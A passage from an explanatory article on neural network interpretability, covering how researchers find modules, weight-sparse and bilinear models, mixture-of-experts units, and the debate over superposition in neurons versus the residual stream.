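They also found weights that mattered mostly for one class in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Without the weights for airplanes, for example, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues rarely found class-specific groups when they clustered neurons. The networks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a search guided by function can find a specialised part that the wiring doesn't reveal.

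### Subnetworks for parts of a rule

Because a mask can be trained to find almost anything, the control matters as much as the search. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used random networks as one control in *Break It Down*. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth did not. A network could solve this by combining a test for "inside" with a test for "touching", or by learning what valid images look like as a whole.

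The researchers trained a mask to find the subnetwork of weights for the "inside" condition. If the network has a separate part for that condition, the subnetwork should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. Removing the subnetwork from the full network should have the opposite effect. They ran similar experiments on a small language model, using grammatical agreement between words.

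Many of the networks showed this pattern, but not always for both halves of a rule. When a ResNet-50 had to combine the number of shapes with whether they touched, it seemed to have a small, separate subnetwork for touching, while its handling of number was more spread out. All but three of the results differed from what the same procedure gave on a randomly initialised network, and the result for number was one of those three. Networks pretrained on text produced separable parts more reliably, but pretraining on images had no such benefit.

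This is better evidence for modules than clustering alone, because it connects each subnetwork to a specific operation. However, researchers have to name the operation in advance, so the search will miss any way of dividing the task that nobody has thought of.

### Groups in language models

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied groups of neurons in T5, a language model from Google. They scored how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems, covering word meanings, facts, and tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Without changing the network, they then used correlations among the neurons to divide each MLP layer into 16 groups, and counted the groups that had more high-scoring neurons than expected by chance.

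| Kind of problem | Specialised groups | Specialised groups in a random division |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

The random division does surprisingly well on problems about word meanings. Many of these problems rely on the same neurons, so a group that happens to contain a few of them looks specialised for many problems at once. The evidence for modules is much stronger for tasks than for word meanings.

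Zhang and colleagues then divided the layers more finely and added noise to the groups that scored highest on several tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered the model's average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, adding noise to whole groups did more damage than adding it to the same number of neurons with the highest individual scores. The neurons in a group therefore seem to depend on one another in ways that individual scores don't capture.

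The results were weaker for Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that has groups of neurons built in. Its average score fell only from 73.23 to 72.78 when it was kept from using the specialised groups and fine-tuned on each task. Fine-tuning may have let other groups take over their functions.

They also followed both models through training. The ranking of groups by how well they handled each problem had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Random groups settled more slowly than the real ones, so the steadying effect of averaging over many neurons does not fully explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer forms coarse modules first, and that the functions of the neurons within them settle later.

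None of these studies gives a full list of a network's modules and what each one does. Most used small networks or models that are now several years old. In 2026, two research teams instead grouped parts by how they jointly affect the output.

### Groups by joint effect

Two neurons can be active together but affect the output differently. When the counting network receives the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons are active, but h1 adds 2 to the output and h2 subtracts 2. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call these effects contributions and look for patterns in them using a method they call CODEC.

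In its simplest form, a contribution is a neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. The team mostly used integrated gradients, a more stable version that averages this response over several steps and makes the contributions add up to the output score. For each of 50,000 photographs, they computed how much every channel (a neuron applied across the whole image) in a layer of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on activations. Each entry in its dictionary is a mode, a set of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. Modes can share channels, unlike the groups from a normalized cut.

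Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, so many active channels contribute little to the network's answer. In early layers, a channel that strongly supported the answer at some places in the image usually also counted strongly against it at others. This link was much weaker in later layers.

The modes also matched image classes better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers. Part of this advantage is built in, because calculating a contribution uses the score of the class the network chose. The ablation results are more convincing. When the team removed 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", the network became much worse at recognising black widows but hardly worse at other classes. When they kept only these channels, the network could recognise almost nothing except black widows. Across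 all 1,000 classes, selecting channels this way worked better than selecting them by activation.

Some modes seem to correspond to parts of objects. Two modes often involved in recognising violins responded to things such as hands and shiny wood, including in photographs of other classes.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to models of the retina. These are small convolutional networks that predict how ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that units inside these models behave much like recorded cells in the retina. Using CODEC, they found that different modes drive the same ganglion cell at different times, and that the visual pattern the cell responds to changes with the combination of active modes. The pattern can be a spot with a contrasting surround, an edge or a texture. Neuroscientists could test these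 predictions in real retinas.

CODEC's modes use only positive contributions, so a neuron like h2, which can only lower the output, would never appear in one. The method was also less effective at ablating classes in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks, and Melander and colleagues have not yet used it to interpret a language model.

### Grouping weight pieces by the shortest description

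VPD, the method that splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, also needs a way to form groups, because one mechanism may use pieces of several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces by looking for the shortest description of which ones the model needs. The cost of a grouping is

cost = Σ s_i × (log₂ k + α × r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, r_i is the number of pieces in group i, and s_i is the number of tokens at which the model needs at least one of those pieces. Each time the model needs a group, the description uses log₂ k bits to identify the group and α bits to describe each piece in it.

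In a decomposition with about 1,000 groups, log₂ k is about 10. If two pieces are each needed at 100 tokens, keeping them separate gives a description length of 2 × 100 × (10 + α), or 2,000 + 200α. The description length after merging them depends on how often they are needed together.

| Tokens where both are needed | Tokens where the merged group is needed | Cost after merging | Merging pays if |
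|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 + 200α | always |
| 50 | 150 | 1,500 + 300α | α is below 5 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,900 + 380α | α is below about 0.56 |

The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges a pair, usually one of those that give the lowest score, where lower is better. A little randomness in the choice helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. It continues until everything is in one group, and the researchers then go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the score.

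Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the algorithm only detects when pieces are needed at the same token. Attention often depends on a query at one token and a key at an earlier one, so the two pieces involved may constantly work together without ever being needed at the same token. The algorithm would then have no basis for grouping them. The researchers also did not tune α carefully, although it largely determines how big the groups are.

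Another problem, shown in the table, is that the algorithm will combine circuits that are always on even if they are unrelated, because merging two pieces always improves its score when they are needed at exactly the same tokens.

Grouping the pieces only after training also makes VPD's test stricter than it has to be. During training, the adversarial search can remove one idle piece of a mechanism and leave another in place, even if the two would later be grouped into a single part that can only be removed whole. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could form the groups during training, though in practice they rarely used the groups because most individual pieces were already easy to interpret.

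## The view that networks should be trained to come apart

The first four views look for neurons, latents, weight pieces or groups in networks that nobody trained to have clean parts. When this fails, it is hard to know whether the method is at fault or the network has no such parts. A fifth view is that the training should change instead. Many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well, so training could favour a set that is easy to separate into parts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as a model whose explanation is inseparable from its computation. This avoids the risk that a substitute, such as a transcoder, misdescribes the layer it replaces.

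Cammarata credits changes in architecture with making an image classifier's neurons readable, though designers made those changes for other reasons. This hints that training networks to be easier to decompose can work.

### Forcing most weights to zero

An ordinary neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so a network can easily spread a concept over many of those numbers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and lowered the number over the first half of training, because this made the models learn better. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

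They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the stream. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. A pruning procedure learns which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each one kept, and freezes the others at their average activations. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

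The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its number of non-zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit for a task badly damaged the sparse model's performance on that task. Widening the sparse model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits.

### Closing a quotation mark

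One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening mark follows a bracket, and the model receives the two as a single token, either (" or ('. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the token. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, single or double, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type. A later attention head uses the first signal to select the token it attends to and the second as the content it copies. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number. The head multiplies it by the key at each earlier token, and the key is large only at the opening mark.

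As an invented example, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the query times the key, so the opening mark gets 403/(403 + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the type signal there is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single mark, the head copies 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 to the end of the string for a double mark and −1.96 for a single one. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single closing mark.

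The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think a researcher might have found this circuit without being given the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit for matching brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections.

### From sparse models to dense ones

The bracket circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head uses a high average to detect a nested list. But the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. This led to the prediction that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models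 of similar ability made the same error on long lists. That is encouraging, although they could share the weakness without sharing the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. The training aimed to keep the output the same as the dense model's when the early steps ran in one model and the rest in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

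Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The experiment therefore shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark, which an ordinary dictionary might also have found, but not that the dense model closes strings in the same steps as the sparse model.

### Checking the circuits, and checking single weights

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and again mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models. Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she". Pruning can evidently assemble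 a circuit for something the model never learned to do. Drori attributes this to the pruning and not the sparse training, but the 16-fold comparison also relies on pruning, so someone needs to repeat that comparison with a stricter procedure.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning the model. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

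About 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, and 9.6% in Drori's, so most failed in both. Even fewer passed in dense models, with 1.5% in one that has the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Part of the gap may arise because single weights in dense models rarely have much effect, which leaves little to explain. One weight in the OpenAI model matters on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length.

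### Letting only a few neurons be active

Training can restrict activations instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token can pass on their output. A language model wrote descriptions of randomly chosen neurons and used them to tell texts that activate a neuron from texts that don't. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For a dense model with as many neurons, it was right 67% of the time, so the extra width explains only a small part of the improvement.

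Because this model's parts are known in advance, it can be used to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and gave both the right number of latents. They compared the directions that the latents write with those that the neurons write, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47, so both recovered the known directions only partly.

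### Layers that can be read from their weights

A bilinear layer consists of gated neurons that skip the nonlinear function and simply multiply their two weighted sums:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that this small change makes it possible to work out what the layer computes from the weights alone. Choose an output direction u, and let w_a and v_a be the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a. The layer's output along u is

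Σ u_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀQx

This is a quadratic form, meaning a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the symmetric matrix Q holds the coefficients. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i with eigenvalues λ_i. If each eigenvector has length 1, then

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and scales it, and the terms do not interact. A researcher can therefore rank the directions by eigenvalue without running the network on any data.

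A layer with two inputs and three neurons might compute x1·x1, x2·x2 and x1·x2. If the output adds the first two and subtracts twice the third, then u = (1, 1, −2), and Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | (x1 − x2)² |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | nothing |

On the input (3, 1), the neurons give 9, 1 and 3, and the output is 9 + 1 − 6 = 4, which equals (3 − 1)². When the inputs are 0 or 1, this layer computes XOR. The eigenvectors reveal a single part that measures the difference between the inputs, although the neurons compute three separate products. A layer with only one neuron, with weights (1, −1) in both W and V, has the same Q, so the eigenvectors don't depend on how training divided the computation among neurons.

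In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found eigenvectors for the top stroke of a 5 and others for its lower part. They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which the network had to accept an image if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Only one eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector matched the picture. The rule suits the method because squaring an image's match with an eigenvector removes the sign, so a picture and its negative score the same.

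In a deeper network, a researcher first needs meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from a sparse autoencoder, so their analysis again depended on data. In a six-layer model, they traced a latent whose activation requires both a negation, such as "not", and a signal favouring words like "bad". The latent then favours words like "good". Two eigenvectors predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.66. They chose this example by hand, and they warn that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, whether or not the network's concepts are.

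The method covers only the MLP layers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention is also built from products, and reports that they perform about as well as standard ones.

### Charging for long connections

Filan and colleagues found that the groups in ordinary networks are poorly insulated from one another. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained networks to have better separated ones. In a brain, a long connection costs energy and space, whereas an artificial network pays nothing for it. Liu and colleagues gave every neuron a position and added a charge to the training loss:

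loss = prediction error + λ × Σ d |w|

Here |w| is the size of a weight and d is the length of its connection. In some experiments, d was 0.1 plus twice the sideways distance. The penalty on a weight is then 0.1 times its size if the two neurons are directly in line, and 1.1 times its size if they are 0.5 apart sideways. From time to time, the procedure also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. These swaps don't change the network's output.

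One network trained to compute two formulas with no shared inputs split into two separate modules, visible in a drawing of its weights. Another was trained to compute the distance between two points, √((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²). One of its layers had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. The wiring isn't always stable, though. In a network for modular addition, adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the final wiring. *Topoformer* (2025) applies related spatial constraints to transformer language models.

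### Are experts interpretable parts?

Engineers divide the MLP layers of many current language models into experts to save computation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that toy mixture-of-experts models mixed features less than dense networks with comparable loss.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts from a handful of neurons. In the best expert, one neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models needed more. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. The comparison favours experts somewhat, because each was tested only on tokens the router had sent it, and the router had therefore already done some of the sorting. However, a mixture model with about 7 billion total parameters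 also did better than a dense model of about that size, so the result isn't simply due to having more neurons to choose from.

Researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts and concluded that they specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. An expert is therefore a reasonable unit for a first map of a model. But each expert is still an MLP with many neurons, and labelling its task doesn't explain how the expert does it. Korznikov and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which the active units of such models remained polysemantic.

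### The cost, and whether the findings carry over

Critics object that nobody will use networks trained this way if they are expensive or weak, and that we may then learn little from their circuits about the models people do use. How much more expensive or weaker these networks are depends heavily on the training method.

| Change to the network | Largest model tested | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights zero (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |
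| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| Bilinear layers (Pearce and colleagues) | 1.1 billion parameters, converted by fine-tuning | About 6% more training data in a small model, and a loss about 0.05 higher after conversion |
| Charge for long connections (Liu and colleagues) | Toy networks | Accuracy on digits down from 98.5% to 98.0%, and about ten times the error on one formula |

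The method that gives the smallest circuits also needs by far the most computation. Gao and colleagues agree that it will never be efficient enough to train the most capable models, because computer chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and handle scattered ones slowly. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training data are limited, sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. That study is about efficiency, not interpretability, and fewer operations don't guarantee less time on such chips. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

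The proponents reply that they don't need to replace ordinary models. A member of the OpenAI team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the team accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and learn which circuits recur. Their evidence that these circuits would also occur in dense models is still indirect. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. The team also suggests bridging a large model to a sparse one only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception, which would be much less work than explaining everything the model does.

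It may also be possible to simplify a model after ordinary training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removed all but about 0.4% of the attention connections between tokens in models of up to 7 billion parameters, without increasing loss. The circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer connections. This method takes much less compute than training a sparse model from scratch and starts from the kind of model people use, but it leaves the MLP layers as dense as before.

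## Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, and why

The first disagreement between the views is about polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated concepts. If networks widely use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons, then each neuron represents parts of many features and studying neurons one at a time is a mistake. Otherwise, training a dictionary to separate the features may be unnecessary. The idea of superposition comes from a toy model small enough to check by hand.

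### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the features that are present. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ measures it along each direction, and the bias b and the ReLU remove small false readings.

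A network with two dimensions can't give each of five features its own dimension. When all the features were always present, the trained network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. As the inputs became sparser, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and then all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about −0.81.

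Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. If every column has a length of about 1.2 and every bias is −0.45, the network recovers a lone feature perfectly. That feature's reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours' readings are 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0.

Errors appear when two features are present. Two neighbours each read 1.45 instead of 1. Two features that are not neighbours cancel each other, so both read 0, and the absent feature between them reads 0.45. The table gives the average squared error if the five features are independent and equally important. In the middle column, the network stores two features exactly and always outputs the average for the other three.

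| Chance that each feature is present | Two stored, three dropped | Five in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature occurs, while the pentagon arrangement causes one only when two features occur together. Making the features ten times rarer therefore reduces the average error from dropping them about tenfold, and the average error from overlap almost a hundredfold.

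In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found the pentagon arrangement when each feature was present a quarter of the time. When each was present one time in a thousand, they found no clean geometry, though none of the overlaps exceeded a certain limit.

The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but its two compressed dimensions are plain sums with no threshold. They resemble a transformer's residual stream more than its MLP neurons, so we can't tell from this model whether neurons mix features.

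### From storing to computing

A layer can in principle compute more functions than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, which form 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up a random tenth of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. About 100 neurons receive both inputs in any given pair, and their average activation can serve as an AND for that pair. If only those two inputs are on, the average is 1. If one of them and an unrelated input are on, about a tenth of the 100 neurons activate and the average is about 0.1. A later layer can tell the two cases apart with a threshold of 0.5.

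The layer makes nearly fifty times as many ANDs available as it has neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 5,000 of them. But this works only when few inputs are on at once. With ten inputs on, the average for a pair with only one input on rises to about 0.9, which would pass the threshold and give a false positive.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that one layer can approximate the AND of every pair of m sparse inputs with a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3). For large m, this is fewer neurons than inputs.

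A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Training seemed to have found them in the network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with 50 neurons and 100 functions, because it did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The network has a fixed random matrix that spreads the inputs over the residual stream, where they overlap, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. They attributed the network's advantage to neurons that correct for this leak, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the leak.

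In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks transformers trained close to their full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition in both places would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The stream also needs compression far more than the neurons do, since it is narrower than an MLP layer and all the layers share it.

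Linsefors also points out that VPD, which splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, found fewer MLP pieces in use than there are MLP neurons. This is weaker evidence than the argument about noise, because VPD's training rewards using few pieces, and VPD can merge several circuits into one piece.

If Linsefors is right, the two camps are describing different parts of the network. Researchers would need learned directions to interpret the residual stream, but could study an MLP layer through its neurons.

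### Virtual weights and interference

Superposition in the stream would cause trouble even for someone who knew every feature. A virtual weight measures how much one part directly picks up, through the stream, from each unit that another part writes. In the pentagon, WᵀW is the full table of virtual weights between the five features going in and the five coming out. Only five of its 25 entries are useful, the ones that connect each feature to itself, with a value of 1.45. The other twenty, called interference weights, exist only because the directions overlap, and ten of them have a value of −1.17, nearly as large in magnitude as the useful ones.

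In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weights are useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly compared two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the actual weights and the ones the network would have with enough room. The second is any weight that does not lower the loss. They then trained two networks from different random starts to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

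In a harder toy model, where each output combines several inputs and 128 features share 16 dimensions, ignoring small weights fails to separate useful weights from interference because the two overlap in size. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary, but they write that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behavior on one prompt at a time.

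### How much interference a small transformer has

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP layer's neurons with 4,096 transcoder latents and wrote out all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

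They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of those additions under the model's own probabilities p. If a weight adds a to the score of just one token, which has probability p, the effectiveness is ½a²p(1 − p). Adding 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.125. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives only 0.0002, because that token is very unlikely either way.

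A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Turner and colleagues count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful.

For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only do harm. It does little harm because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which is the more common continuation. Both ends of the "utions" weight are tokens, so a badly trained dictionary cannot have caused it.

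Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights help. But a latent that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic script down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

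How much of the model counts as interference depends on the criterion. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so did harm on average, though many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The removable share is larger when weights are judged by their effect on the output. In a model whose training loss was about 3.3, deleting the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

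The description is still long after the interference is removed. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that the remaining density comes from describing the model in terms of tokens and latents, and that a better set of parts would need fewer connections.

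This is good evidence for superposition in the stream, at least in a tiny model with a narrow stream. It provides little evidence about neurons, because the clearest case of interference is on a path that bypasses them.

### Reactions to Cammarata's essay

The claim that early researchers had misread superposition into image models spread well beyond the field. MIT Technology Review covered it on 19 October 2026, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the magazine's report. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another the most important AI paper of the year.

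Other researchers were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and said the basic problems are as hard as they were before it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also objected that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

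Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far. He said the essay was not a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a person could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Hilton's objection therefore applies more to the essay's optimism about understanding whole models than to its account of polysemantic neurons.

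The objections to Goodfire's November paper concern how far its results extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' closed models, though at least some probably do.

inneratom-ai raised a more specific problem with mixture-of-experts models, the kind that Tigges and colleagues studied. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. However, this is true only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. Much of the tidiness there seems to come from sorting the text beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model in Goodfire's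 paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group also plans to test the 90% estimate.

### What each account explains better

Superposition explains why learned features can be interpretable when neurons are not. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents for most of the two-word phrases they tested but hardly any matching neurons, as one would expect if the network spreads each phrase over many neurons. Superposition also fits an older result that Cammarata cites against his own view. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

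Cammarata's account, recursive generalization, is that a neuron takes on one related case after another. This better explains why the features that share a neuron are so often related. If a network combined features only because they rarely interfere, we would not expect it to combine related ones more often than unrelated ones. Recursive generalization also more easily explains how InceptionV1's last layer became readable without extra neurons.

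Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which is further evidence against superposition in neurons. If one pole of a neuron served two unrelated features, the neuron's fixed output vector would push towards both whenever that pole was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. The two poles could still serve unrelated features without interfering with each other.

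Some evidence fits both accounts. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's strong activations are the easiest to describe. Weak activations could be harder to describe because they are only loosely related to the neuron's main function, or because they are interference from other features.

### Telling the accounts apart

Retraining the same model from several random starts would be one useful test. In the 2025 toy model, the useful weights agreed between runs and the interference did not. If neurons combine concepts arbitrarily, the combinations should also differ between runs. That alone would not refute Cammarata's view, because a neuron that starts with a different flower may reasonably end up responding to something other than broccoli. The concepts in each combination would also have to be no more closely related than expected by chance.

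That comparison needs care because features that never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that were never present at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. Two makes of car are closely related but seldom appear in the same photograph, so a neuron that responds to both could be consistent with either account. A fair test would use pairs of concepts that occur together equally rarely and measure whether related pairs share neurons more often than unrelated ones.

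Researchers could also save copies of a model throughout training and record how each new concept joins a neuron. Cammarata's account requires intermediate steps, like "diy" between "iy" and "do it yourself". Under superposition, a concept could join a neuron with no such link.

The most direct experiment would add invented concepts to the training data, each rare and unrelated to anything else, and then train models with progressively fewer neurons. Cammarata's test with ten neurons did not cover this case, because the curves those neurons had to detect are common. Superposition predicts that the narrower models would represent the invented concepts on neurons already used for other things, and that later layers could still tell the concepts apart. Cammarata's account predicts that the models would merge the invented concepts into coarser ones or fail to learn them.

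## Whether attention heads are the units of attention

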